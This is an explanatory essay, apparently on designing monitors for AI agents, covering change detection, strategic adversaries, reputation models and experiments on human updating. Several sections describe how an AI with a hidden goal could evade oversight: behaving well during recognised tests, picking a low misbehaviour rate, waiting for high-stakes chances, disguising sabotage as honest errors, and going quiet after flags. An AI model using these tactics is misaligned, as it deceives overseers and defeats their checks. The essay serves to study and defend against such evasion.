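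After a change, 10 percent of actions add 2.30 to the sum and 90 percent subtract 0.095. The sum therefore rises by 0.144 per action on average and reaches the threshold of 6.9 after about 48 actions (6.9 / 0.144). Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) show in *Quickest Change Detection* that a threshold equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.9, produces false alarms no more often than once per 1,000 normal actions on average. In this example the true average is only about one per 30,000, mainly because the sum moves up in large jumps and often overshoots the threshold.

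Raising the threshold by 2.3 adds about 16 actions to the delay and makes the guaranteed interval between false alarms ten times longer, which is a good tradeoff when the change is large. A small change takes much longer to detect. If the flag rate rises only from 1 to 2 percent, a test designed for that change, with the same guarantee, takes about 1,800 actions.

As with the polygraph, how much to trust an alarm depends on the base rate. If real changes happen once per 10,000 actions and false alarms once per 30,000, about three alarms in four are correct. If real changes instead happen once per million actions, there are about 33 false alarms for every correct one.

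Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's worst-case measure of delay somewhat pessimistic, since natural changes don't usually come at the worst moment. That pessimism is more useful for a monitor that may face a strategic adversary, because an adversary might well start just after a long clean run, when the sum is at zero. The 48-action estimate already assumes this. But Lorden's measure still takes the flag rate after the change as given, and an adversary can change that too, for example by going quiet after a flag.

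### Known rates and independent flags

These figures depend on knowing the flag rates before and after the change. The sum tends to fall only while fewer than about 4 percent of actions are flagged. If a software update raises the harmless flag rate from 1 to 4 percent, the monitor will raise a false alarm every few hundred actions. But if an attack raises the rate to only 3 percent, the sum still tends to fall, and the monitor will detect the attack only if several flags cluster by chance.

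A monitor with plenty of seemingly normal data can still get the normal rate wrong. If the agent was already misbehaving when the monitor measured that rate, the misbehaviour becomes part of the baseline. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, first fixed how quickly the test must detect a given change, then tried to make false alarms as rare as possible. This approach suits a monitor that knows more about the attack it must catch than about normal behaviour.

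The other assumption is that flags are independent within a given regime. Suppose flags still make up 1 percent of normal actions but come in runs of three, each caused by a single failing tool. Every run then triggers an alarm, so false alarms arrive about every 300 actions instead of every 30,000. Xie and colleagues note that values in real data streams often depend on earlier ones, and that behaviour may keep shifting after a change. Both tests have versions for dependent data, but each likelihood ratio has to be calculated given the earlier results, as with repeated polygraph tests.

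### Returning to normal

Factories usually reset Page's sum to zero after an alarm because someone has repaired the machine. A monitor of AI agents can't justify a reset just because a reviewer has read the alert. Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, studied this problem with hospitals in mind, since nobody can reset a hospital whose performance seems to have worsened. They let the sum keep running after an alarm but capped it. The chart signals trouble while the sum stays high and a return to normal once it has fallen far enough.

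Capping the sum lets the monitor relax much sooner after a long bad regime. After 1,000 actions in the bad regime, an uncapped sum would be about 144. If the agent then returned to normal, the sum would take roughly 1,900 actions to fall below 6.9 again. With a cap of 13.8, twice the threshold, the sum takes at most about 97 normal actions on average to fall that far. Lau and Gandy proved that a capped chart is optimal in a sense that extends Moustakides's result to repeated changes in both directions.

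Even with the cap, confirming the return to normal takes about twice as long as detecting the change, because a clean action is weak evidence. Nine actions in ten are clean even in the bad regime. A monitor that relaxes after ten clean actions does so too early, and one that is still on high alert after several hundred normal actions is probably reacting to its own history. A chart can also give no signal when the evidence is unclear. In one of Lau and Gandy's examples, the sum is capped at 6, and the chart signals trouble at 5 or above, normal operation at 1 or below, and nothing in between. This produces fewer wrong signals, but also fewer signals overall.

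### When the monitor learns only by looking

So far the monitor has seen every action, so a quiet period has been good news. If the monitor checks only some actions, a quiet period may just mean that the bad actions went unchecked. New York City's inspections of illegally subdivided homes show how hard this is to notice. When inspectors chose which complaints to follow up, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13 percent of cases. After the city began predicting which buildings were dangerous, the figure rose above 70 percent. Precision improved, but the figure doesn't cover the buildings that inspectors no longer visited.

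*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), which cites the New York case, models this problem. A hidden state switches between high and low risk. For example, risk could be high while a new software exploit is circulating and low after a patch. Opportunities for an infraction arise only when risk is high. The monitor chooses an intensity from 0 to 100 percent, which is also the probability that it detects and stops an infraction. The resources it uses are proportional to that intensity.

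A detection proves that risk is high, so the monitor's belief in high risk jumps to 1. Between detections, the belief p changes at the rate

ρ_L(1 − p) − ρ_H p − p(1 − p)λxy

where ρ_L is the rate of switching from low to high risk, ρ_H the rate of switching back, λ the rate at which opportunities arise when risk is high, x the share of opportunities that agents take, and y the monitoring intensity. The first two terms pull the belief towards its long-run average. The last term is what the monitor learns from finding nothing, and it is zero if the monitor isn't looking.

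In Che and colleagues' numerical example, taking the unit of time to be a month, the state switches between low and high risk at a rate of 1 a month in each direction, and opportunities for infractions arise at a rate of four a month. Suppose for now that agents take every opportunity. Each undetected infraction costs 1, and full monitoring costs 1.5 a month. A monitor that never looks ends up believing there is a 50 percent chance of high risk. One that always looks and finds nothing can lower this to 19 percent but no further, because the state may have just switched. This is the same kind of floor as the 10h in the flag example. If the monitor stops looking when its belief is 30 percent, the belief rises to 47 percent within a month.

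### Why past data can be worthless

One way to use past data is to monitor only when doing so lowers the immediate expected loss. In the example, this means monitoring when p × 4 is more than 1.5, or when p is above 37.5 percent. Che and colleagues call this policy myopic because it ignores what the monitor might learn. They prove that its long-run expected loss equals that of a monitor that ignores all past data and acts on the average risk alone.

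The monitor that ignores the data would look all the time here, since the average risk of 50 percent is above the cutoff of 37.5 percent, and it would lose 1.5 a month in monitoring costs. The myopic monitor loses the same amount. It pays to look while its belief is above the cutoff, and at the cutoff looking and not looking are equally expensive. Not looking is cheaper only below the cutoff, but the monitor's belief can fall that far only if it keeps looking, and it eases off as soon as the belief reaches the cutoff. If monitoring is so expensive that the cutoff is above 50 percent, the myopic monitor eventually stops looking altogether, just as it would with no data.

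The result holds only if active monitoring is the sole source of information. If victims or whistleblowers sometimes report infractions, the myopic monitor's belief can fall while it isn't monitoring, and past data can then reduce its losses. An AI developer that takes user complaints seriously would benefit in the same way.

### Why the best policy keeps looking

The best policy keeps monitoring even when the belief that risk is high falls somewhat below the myopic cutoff. With the illustration's discount rate, the best cutoff is about 30 percent. At that belief, the monitor works at about 48 percent of full intensity, where the reassurance from finding nothing exactly offsets the chance that risk has risen again. Its belief stays at 30 percent until it detects something, then jumps to 100 percent. Full monitoring with no further detections takes about three weeks to bring the belief back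 to 30 percent.

At 30 percent, full monitoring costs 1.5 a month and prevents an expected loss of only 1.2, so it appears to waste money. But it can also reveal that risk is high, in which case monitoring prevents losses of 4 a month. If agents' behaviour stays fixed, the gain in this example is modest, with losses about 3 percent lower than under the myopic policy, or nearly 6 percent lower if the monitor weights future and present losses equally. Partial monitoring is best only when infractions are neither very rare nor very common. The best policy eventually stops monitoring if they are rare enough and always monitors fully if they are common enough, so in either case past data makes no difference in the long run.

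A monitor that watches many kinds of activity has to divide its attention. Che and colleagues suggest giving each kind a priority score based on both the harm that checking it would prevent and what the monitor would learn. The method is an approximation, but the score of an activity that looks safe rises while nobody checks it, so the monitor doesn't ignore it permanently. *Predictive Enforcement* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, applied the argument to policing and warned of the opposite error. If police collect data mainly where they already expect crime and don't allow for this, they may over-police neighbourhoods that have traditionally had high crime.

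### Offenders who respond to monitoring

Che and colleagues then let agents decide whether to offend. An agent who gets an opportunity takes it if the expected monitoring intensity is below the benefit of the infraction divided by the penalty. If the benefit is 3 and the penalty is 10, expected monitoring of more than 30 percent deters everyone. But the monitor can't commit to that level, because once nobody offends it has no reason to spend resources on monitoring.

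In the example, agents facing a monitor that ignores the data take 75 percent of their opportunities to offend. A harsher penalty doesn't change this, because the monitor responds by looking less. The myopic monitor faces at least as many infractions, but it also monitors less, which keeps its total loss the same. A monitor that also wants to learn has its own reason to keep looking, which partly substitutes for a commitment to stay vigilant. Knowing this, agents offend less than they would against the myopic monitor, and harsher penalties reduce infractions further.

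The benefit disappears if the agents can see the monitor's data, because they then know how suspicious it is and adjust. In the example, they take 37.5 percent of opportunities when the monitor is certain that risk is high and 75 percent when it puts the chance of high risk at 50 percent. Either way, looking prevents an expected loss of 1.5 a month, which equals the cost of looking. The monitor therefore gains nothing by finding out whether risk is high, and all three policies lead to the same loss. For AI systems, this is a good reason to keep alert logs and suspicion scores where the monitored agents can't read them.

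The model fits some threats to AI agents better than others. It assumes many offenders, each of whom rarely gets an opportunity and so ignores how an infraction will affect later monitoring. Outsiders who plant instructions in web pages while a particular weakness lasts fit this description fairly well. A single AI with a hidden goal does not, because its copies may get thousands of opportunities and it could give up some of them to make the monitor relax. The model also treats every detection as proof, but a flag in the earlier example multiplied the odds by only 10, so a monitor that became certain after each flag would be wrong most of the time.

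## What changes when the adversary anticipates the monitor

Page's and Shiryaev's tests both require an estimate of how often a bad system triggers flags. A strategic adversary chooses that rate, so the likelihood ratio of a flag or a clean action depends partly on the monitor's guess about the adversary's plan. Two monitors with the same prior and the same records can reach very different conclusions if they guess differently.

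*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that runs a new coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. After release, people will use it 10,000 times. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1 percent of tasks, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99^1,000, and a perfect score would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naive safety case because it assumes the AI has no strategy.

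An assistant that can recognise a test will behave well in all 1,000 tests, so the odds stay even. Now suppose it can't tell tests from real use, but it can choose how often to write insecure code and wants to do so as often as possible after release. If it writes insecure code in a share q of tasks, the expected number of times it does so in 10,000 tasks after release is 10,000q(1 − q)^1,000. This number is largest when q is about 0.1 percent, which gives the assistant a 37 percent chance of passing the tests.

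| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Can't recognise tests, picks the best rate | 37% | 27% |
| Recognises tests | 100% | 50% |

Hiding the difference between tests and real use limits the harm more than it exposes the adversary. After release, the assistant that can't recognise tests writes insecure code about 10 times, while the assistant that can recognise them can do so 10,000 times.

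### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an adversary would attack in 10 percent of its tasks and the monitor would notice every attack. The adversary would complete 50 tasks without attacking only 0.5 percent of the time, so 50 clean tasks cut the odds that the system is an adversary about 190-fold. From a prior of 2 percent, the probability falls to 0.01 percent.

Suppose the monitor puts half of that 2 percent on an adversary that is waiting for a better chance and will do nothing wrong until it comes. The probability of a clean record from an adversary is then 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 1, or just over 50 percent. The 50 clean tasks therefore halve the odds of an adversary, and its probability falls to about 1 percent. Another thousand clean tasks would leave it at about 1 percent, which is a problem for any evaluator that relies on months of deployment without an incident.

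The monitor can, however, infer from the record which kind of adversary to worry about. The patient and impatient kinds were equally likely at the start, but after 50 clean tasks, the patient kind accounts for 99.5 percent of the remaining suspicion.

### How long an adversary would wait

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through actions, such as giving accurate information or doing useful work. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a time, to build the trust that makes a betrayal worthwhile. The theory also describes when the enemy benefits from betraying that trust.

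When an adversary should betray depends on what it could gain later and how likely it is to be retired first. Suppose it can betray only once, because nobody will trust it afterwards. Betrayal would gain it 1 on 95 percent of its tasks, 20 on 4 percent and 100 on 1 percent. After each task, there is a 2 percent chance that the developer retires it. If it holds out for 100, its expected gain is about 33, so it should turn down every chance to gain 20. If the chance of retirement is 10 percent instead, the expected gain from waiting is only about 11, so it should take the 20.

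The patient adversary attacks in 1 percent of tasks, so 50 clean tasks cut the odds that the AI is an adversary by a factor of only 1.7. The adversary that expects to be retired sooner attacks in 5 percent of tasks, so 50 clean tasks cut the odds by a factor of 13.

These figures assume that the monitor doesn't know how much the agent could have gained from each task. If it knows that none of the 50 tasks offered a gain above 1, the clean record doesn't help rule out either adversary. If it knows that the agent properly did a task that offered a gain of 100, that task alone rules out both, provided the agent noticed the opportunity and thought it was real. A monitor should therefore give much more weight to what the agent could have gained than to the length of its record.

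### Good behaviour that proves nothing

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) worked out when good behaviour becomes evidence. In its model, a chain store faces possible competitors one at a time. Each competitor either stays out or enters the market, and the store responds to entry by giving way or by starting a price war that costs both sides money. If everyone knows that the store loses by fighting, it will give way to the last competitor, because there is no one left to deter. The next-to-last competitor foresees this and enters, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor, back to the first.

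Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. This gives a "weak" store a reason to fight too, because competitors will then keep believing that it might be strong. In one of their examples, competitors initially believe there is a 10 percent chance that the store is strong, and a competitor that enters gains half a unit if the store gives way and loses half a unit if the store fights.

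With five or more competitors left, even a weak store would certainly fight an entrant, so competitors stay out, and a price war would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The third-from-last competitor is the first to enter. A weak store fights that competitor only a third of the time, so a price war has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the store is strong from 10 to 25 percent. If the next competitor also enters and the store fights again, the probability rises to 50 percent. A weak store never fights the last competitor, so a price war then would prove that the store is strong.

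An AI with a hidden goal is like the weak store, except that it protects its reputation with careful work instead of price wars. While it expects many more tasks, it does exactly what a harmless system would do, so its good behaviour is no evidence either way. Good behaviour becomes informative when the AI expects few more tasks, for example just before a retirement it knows about. Those last tasks are also the ones in which an adversary has the least reason to hold back.

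A slight doubt is enough to support this kind of imitation. In the same example, competitors who see only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the store is strong still stay out as long as more than ten of them are left. When no competitor enters, nobody learns anything about the store, just as a dealer stops learning once trade stops.

### Hiding among honest mistakes

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single retreat proves that the store is weak. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to cases without such proof. It studies people with inside information who make misleading announcements to move a market. Inside information is often wrong, so the public can't tell a lie from an honest error, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

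Coding agents make honest mistakes, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that an AI might favour misbehaviour that looks like one. Suppose a harmless agent accidentally leaves a security hole in 2 percent of tasks, and an adversary leaves one in 3 percent because it also adds a deliberate hole in 1 percent. Each hole then multiplies the odds that the agent is an adversary by only 1.5, and about 40 clean tasks bring the odds back to where they were, so the adversary can recover the monitor's trust after every act of sabotage.

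If the monitor has the rates right, the recovery is never quite complete on average, but the expected evidence would take about 2,100 tasks, including 21 deliberate holes, to raise the odds 100-fold. Making a model more reliable also makes sabotage easier to detect. If the harmless agent made such errors in only 0.1 percent of tasks, and the adversary still added its 1 percent, about 280 tasks and 3 deliberate holes would be enough.

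### Going quiet after a flag

An adversary that knows about a flag can also wait for the monitor to relax. In the earlier change-detection example, a flag multiplied the odds by 10 and about 24 clean actions cancelled it. That calculation assumes a bad system keeps misbehaving at the same rate after the flag. If it always stops misbehaving for the next 24 actions, those actions look the same as a harmless system's, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay unchanged.

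If the monitor thinks that half of adversaries would stop misbehaving after a flag, the 24 clean actions multiply the odds by about 0.55 instead of 0.1, leaving them 5.5 times as high as before the flag. If the monitor ignores this possibility, its suspicion falls too quickly, and an adversary can learn how long to wait before misbehaving again.

Going quiet gives the adversary fewer chances to do harm, though. If it sets off a flag every 10 actions on average and then waits for 24, it is active only 29 percent of the time, so the monitor has prevented most of the harm without identifying it. The tactic also fails if the adversary doesn't know when it has set off a flag, which is another reason to keep alert logs private. Blocking an action reveals the flag, so when the action is harmless enough to let through, flagging it silently keeps later evidence more informative.

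### Filters that expect disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built this kind of anticipation into a spam filter in *Adversarial Classification*. They started with an ordinary filter that scores each message by multiplying likelihood ratios for its words, then worked out how a spammer who knew the filter would respond. For each spam message, the spammer finds the set of changes that gets it through with the least loss to himself, and makes them if that loss is smaller than his gain from getting the message through.

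The filter then updates only the probability of seeing a given message if it is spam. The share of spam and the way legitimate messages look stay the same. The new probability is the total probability of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, plus the original probability of this message as spam if the spammer would have left it unchanged.

Suppose that 20 percent of legitimate messages and 1 percent of undisguised spam look like newsletters, while 0.1 percent of legitimate messages and 50 percent of undisguised spam advertise miracle cures. Looking like a newsletter then divides the odds of spam by 20. If spammers disguise all their miracle-cure ads as newsletters, 51 percent of spam looks like a newsletter, and looking like one multiplies the odds of spam by about 2.5. An undisguised miracle-cure ad, which used to multiply the odds by 500, is now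 more likely to be legitimate.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter designed to anticipate evasion on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the new filter missed 93. The new filter also blocked no legitimate messages, compared with 2 for the ordinary filter, because it no longer relied on the assumption that spam would be blatant. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter, with the new filter missing 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter missing 408.

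These are close to best-case results, since the spammer behaved exactly as the filter's model predicted and each side knew the other's costs. A monitor should keep some probability on both clumsy and well-disguised adversaries, because if it expected only good disguises, it would ignore the clumsy ones. The result also didn't last when the two sides took turns adapting. The spammer kept switching between sets of innocent-looking words, and the filter's performance rose and fell without settling. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking gradual change don't solve this problem, because those methods don't allow the change to depend on the filter.

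### Closer inspection with a way back

Another response is to change how closely the monitor watches. The economist Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988 to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are low. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests the scheme. The regulator puts firms into two groups and inspects one more often than the other. A firm caught breaking the rules in the less-inspected group moves to the more-inspected group. If it passes an inspection there, it has a chance of moving back.

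In one of Cason and Gangadharan's settings, a firm in the lightly watched group has a 20 percent chance of inspection and faces a fine of 50, while a firm in the closely watched group has a 50 percent chance and faces a fine of 300. Obeying the rules costs 200 per period, and after each period there is a 90 percent chance that the game continues. A closely watched firm that breaks the rules expects to pay only 150 in fines per period, so it would break them if it considered one period alone. But if passing an inspection gives it a 90 percent chance of returning to the lightly watched group, obeying reduces its total expected cost from 1,500 to about 880. If that chance is only 10 percent, obeying would cost about 1,740, so the closer watch doesn't give the firm enough reason to obey.

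Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms. In the setting with the 90 percent chance, the theory predicts that everyone in the closely watched group complies and nobody in the other group does. The actual compliance rates were 63 and 11 percent, so people responded to the incentives in the predicted direction, but less strongly. Cason and Gangadharan also cite a study of American paper mills, which found that regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for compliance, that regulators tolerate some violations in return for better behaviour elsewhere.

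The scheme suits small, repairable harms. In the example, a firm that follows its best strategy spends 69 percent of its time in the lightly watched group and breaks the rules the whole time it is there. A monitor of AI agents can't accept that for actions such as deleting a production database, so it needs strict checks on those actions in both groups. An adversary can also behave well to stay in the lightly watched group, then strike once. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposed moving firms into the closely watched group at random and letting them out only after they pass an inspection. This required fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme, and an adversary can't avoid the closer watch by behaving well.

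Some schemes add a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations if inspectors never make mistakes. If they sometimes do, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator inspects all of them all the time. Similarly, if a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of an AI agent's actions, the agent has a 95 percent chance of at least one false flag within 300 actions. If one flag meant permanent suspicion, the monitor would soon treat nearly every harmless agent as an adversary.

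### A check on suspicion that needs no answers

A monitor can interpret what it sees in many ways, depending on what it guesses about the adversary's strategy. But the rules of probability still require its expected posterior to equal its prior, so its revisions must average to zero, like the dealer's price revisions.

Suppose a monitor gives a 5 percent probability that a system is an adversary, expects a flag with 10 percent probability and would raise its suspicion to 30 percent if one appeared. If no flag appears, its suspicion must fall to x, where

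0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × x = 5%

so x is 2.2 percent. A monitor that stays at 5 percent when there is no flag has an average posterior of 7.5 percent, so it is overrating flags or underrating their absence. This holds whatever the adversary's strategy is, because the calculation uses only the monitor's own beliefs.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test of whether someone changes their mind too much. They defined two quantities for a belief p in a yes-or-no question:

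movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all changes

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single update, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2 × old p − 1) × (old p − new p). The first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero because the expected posterior equals the prior. In the flag example, the average movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.0069.

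Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so a monitor that starts at 5 percent and updates correctly has an expected total movement of at most 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, however long it runs. Suppose a monitor jumps to 30 percent after each alert and then falls back to 5 percent, and does this ten times. Each jump adds 0.25², or 0.0625. If each return is a single step, the total movement is 1.25, about 26 times that limit, and the monitor is no more certain than when it began. Because movement is never negative, a monitor that updates correctly would reach that total less than 4 percent of the time. If each return takes many small steps, the total is closer to 0.63, which is weaker evidence of incorrect updating but should still occur less than 8 percent of the time.

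The test applies to questions with a fixed answer, such as whether a model has had a hidden goal all along. If the question is whether an attack is happening now, the answer can change, so repeated swings in suspicion may be justified.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and those whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Beliefs move too much when people overreact to new signals or neglect base rates, and too little when they underreact to signals or cling strongly to a prior belief.

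A developer could run the test on a monitor's logged probabilities without knowing which systems were adversaries. The test would need a lot of data, because Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. If the truth eventually comes out in every case, this takes about 63 cases that start at 5 percent, or about 3,000 that start at 0.1 percent. A monitor that ignores half of its alerts can still pass, since its beliefs may be correct for the evidence it does use. And no single case can show that a monitor's beliefs moved too little.

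### The wrong suspect at the wrong agency

Suspicion can also stay fixed on the wrong suspect. Robert Hanssen, an agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003) reports that he betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, the FBI searched for another spy. It decided early on that this spy worked at the CIA and investigated a CIA employee at length. The Inspector General concluded that the FBI had focused from the outset on "the wrong suspect at the wrong agency".

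It was reasonable to suspect the CIA, since Ames had worked there, but the FBI left little room for another answer. CBS News, reporting on a later review by the Inspector General, described a refusal to consider that the spy could be one of the FBI's own agents. In Bayes' rule, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose investigators had put a 10 percent probability on a spy inside the FBI and then found a clue that was 20 times more likely if the spy worked there. The probability would have risen to 69 percent. If they had started from zero, they would have had to attribute the same clue to someone at the CIA, and evidence that cleared one CIA officer would only have made the others look more suspicious.

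Meanwhile the FBI was complacent about Hanssen. He broke into colleagues' computers to read secret files, then reported the break-in as a demonstration of poor security, and nobody questioned it. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he needed it to connect a colour printer. The FBI recorded neither incident in his personnel or security file, so nobody reading those files could have seen a pattern. He also searched the FBI's case system for his own name, but the bureau reviewed its search logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

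None of these incidents alone shows that someone is a spy, and they look more telling in hindsight. But a colleague who kept a list of them would have had good reason to look more closely. Hanssen's known spying also had long gaps. Apart from one failed approach to Russian military intelligence in 1993, he did no known spying between 1991 and 1999, so someone could have watched him for several years and found little evidence of it.

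### When the lack of evidence is itself suspicious

A capable adversary would leave little evidence, so a lack of evidence should not reassure a monitor much. This is why a clean record could only halve the odds when half of the prior was on a patient adversary. If an adversary can imitate a harmless system perfectly, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the monitor's suspicion should not change.

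The reply doesn't justify more suspicion. After 50 clean tasks, the monitor in that example could be 99.5 percent sure that if there was an adversary, it was patient. But the monitor also had to conclude that an adversary was half as likely as before. Someone who confuses these two conclusions will grow more suspicious as clean tasks accumulate.

A spotless record can be evidence of guilt if the adversary avoids false alarms that harmless agents set off. Suppose harmless agents set off false alarms in 1 percent of actions, while a very careful adversary never does. A harmless agent would get through 300 actions without a flag only 5 percent of the time, so a spotless record would multiply the odds of this adversary by about 20. But a single flag would then prove that the agent isn't this adversary. A monitor can't treat both a flag and its absence as signs of guilt, because its expected posterior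 must equal its prior. An adversary that expected this reasoning would also set off a few harmless flags on purpose, so that the monitor could no longer use its record to distinguish it from a harmless agent.

A lack of evidence is equally consistent with every well-behaved system, so it gives no reason to suspect one more than another. Suspicion has to come from another source, such as the developer's knowledge of how it trained the model. That suspicion can still justify precautions if an attack would do enough harm. To reduce the suspicion, a monitor needs evidence that the adversary can't easily shape. Tests that the AI can't tell from real use provide some. Kovařík and colleagues also expect developers to combine testing with methods that don't rely on observed behaviour, such as mathematical proofs and reasoning about the AI's design.

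## Experiments on how people update their suspicion

Shiryaev's rule requires the chance that the regime changes before each action and the likelihood ratio of the monitor's next observation. A person reviewing an agent's actions has to estimate both, usually without calculating. In experiments, psychologists have told people both numbers and measured how well they used them.

### Coloured balls

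Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, asked 40 people at the University of Chicago to watch a computer draw balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. After each of ten draws, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. They earned more the closer their answers were to the truth, and after the tenth draw they learned whether and when the computer had switched.

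Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch before each draw (2, 5, 10 or 20 percent) and the main colour's share of each bin (60, 75 or 90 percent). A blue ball therefore multiplied the odds that the switch had happened by 1.5, 3 or 9. Both settings stayed on the screen throughout, and they greatly affect the probability of a switch. If the first two balls are blue, Shiryaev's rule gives a 7 percent probability that the switch has happened when the chance of a switch is 2 percent and the main colour's share is 60 percent. The probability is 96 percent when the chance is 20 percent and the share is 90 percent.

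Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but by too little. A blue ball typically raised their estimate by 8 percentage points, while applying Bayes' rule to their own previous estimate would have raised it by 16. A red ball should have lowered it by 3 points but left it almost unchanged.

Participants underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. Where switches were most common and balls most informative, their estimate rose by 12 points instead of 23. Where switches were rarest and balls least informative, it rose by 2 points instead of 6. Massey and Wu point to the larger shortfall in the unstable setting, but it is no larger as a proportion, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Their other two experiments are more convincing.

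In one experiment, 32 students saw sequences of balls that Massey and Wu had chosen so that the correct probability that a switch had happened was always about 40, 50 or 60 percent. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give about 41 percent if the chance of a switch is 5 percent and each bin is 60 percent one colour. The less striking sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red gives the same probability if the chance of a switch is 15 percent and each bin is 80 percent one colour. Students tended to answer too high in settings like the first and too low in settings like the second.

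In the other experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once the probability of the blue bin passed 50 percent. They switched at 11 percent on average in the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, but waited until 90 percent in the most unstable setting with the most precise signals.

These students changed their predictions 42 percent more often than Bayes' rule justified, whereas the participants who stated probabilities mostly underreacted. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability adjust their last answer too little, while people choosing between two colours can only keep their answer or switch. A reviewer who can only allow or block an action may therefore overreact to alerts that would barely change the score given by a reviewer who rates risk.

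### System neglect

Massey and Wu's explanation, which they call "system neglect", is that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. This builds on work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found that people give too much weight to how striking evidence looks and too little to how reliable it is. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 percent of the time. Getting 4 heads in 5 flips multiplies the odds that it is the 70 percent coin by about 13, and getting 32 heads in 60 flips multiplies them by about 30, yet people find the first result more convincing.

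People who show system neglect still respond to differences between systems, but too weakly. Massey and Wu fitted an adjusted version of Bayes' rule to the first experiment and found that participants behaved as if a 2 percent chance of a switch were 3.4 percent and a 20 percent chance were 10 percent, so they treated a tenfold difference as about threefold.

*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu) found the same pattern in 30 people who did the task in a brain scanner. They treated a 1 percent chance of a switch as 3.7 percent and a 10 percent chance as 6.5 percent. Their sensitivity to signal strength was related to activity in one brain network, and their sensitivity to the chance of a switch was related to activity in another, so a person might judge signal strength well but the chance of a switch poorly, or the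 reverse.

The journal eLife published the reviews alongside the paper. One reviewer argued that many other explanations would fit the data. Participants might have pulled each setting towards the average of those in the experiment, moved their answers closer to 50 percent, discounted extreme values or, in some cases, ignored the numbers. The reviewer also noted that people are bad at reasoning with probabilities presented as numbers.

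Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with most of this. The matched sequences are evidence against people shading their answers towards 50 percent, because the right answers were the same in every setting. But they don't rule out a pull towards the average, since someone who treated every setting as average would make exactly the errors Massey and Wu found. The students who predicted colours didn't have to state probabilities, but they still had to read them.

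The explanation matters for training. If reviewers pull their judgments towards the average of what they have seen, practice on a realistic mix of cases should help. If they don't think about base rates when an alert appears, the mix of cases will matter less than whether the software takes the base rate into account for them.

### Twenty rounds in one setting

Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, gave each of 240 people 20 rounds in only one of the 12 settings. Because each person saw a single setting, a pull towards the experiment's average can't explain their errors. The pattern was somewhat weaker than before but still clear, so averaging explains at most part of it, unless people brought an average with them from everyday life.

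Practice raised participants' earnings only slightly, from 84.2 percent of what someone using Bayes' rule would have earned in the first four rounds to 86.6 percent in the last four. Most of the improvement came in settings with precise signals. People learned least where a red ball often came right after a new blue one, which made the blue ball look like a false alarm. The frequency of such reversals explained 40 percent of the variation in learning between settings, although 12 settings are too few for much confidence in that figure.

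A reviewer of AI agents probably learns even less from experience than the participants did. Li and colleagues told participants after every round whether and when the switch had happened, but a reviewer may never find out whether an alert was right. Li and colleagues suggest that organisations wait before reacting to a sign of change, keep better records, and use fixed policies to limit individual discretion. A monitor can wait safely only if it can hold back an irreversible action in the meantime.

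### Before and after a serious incident

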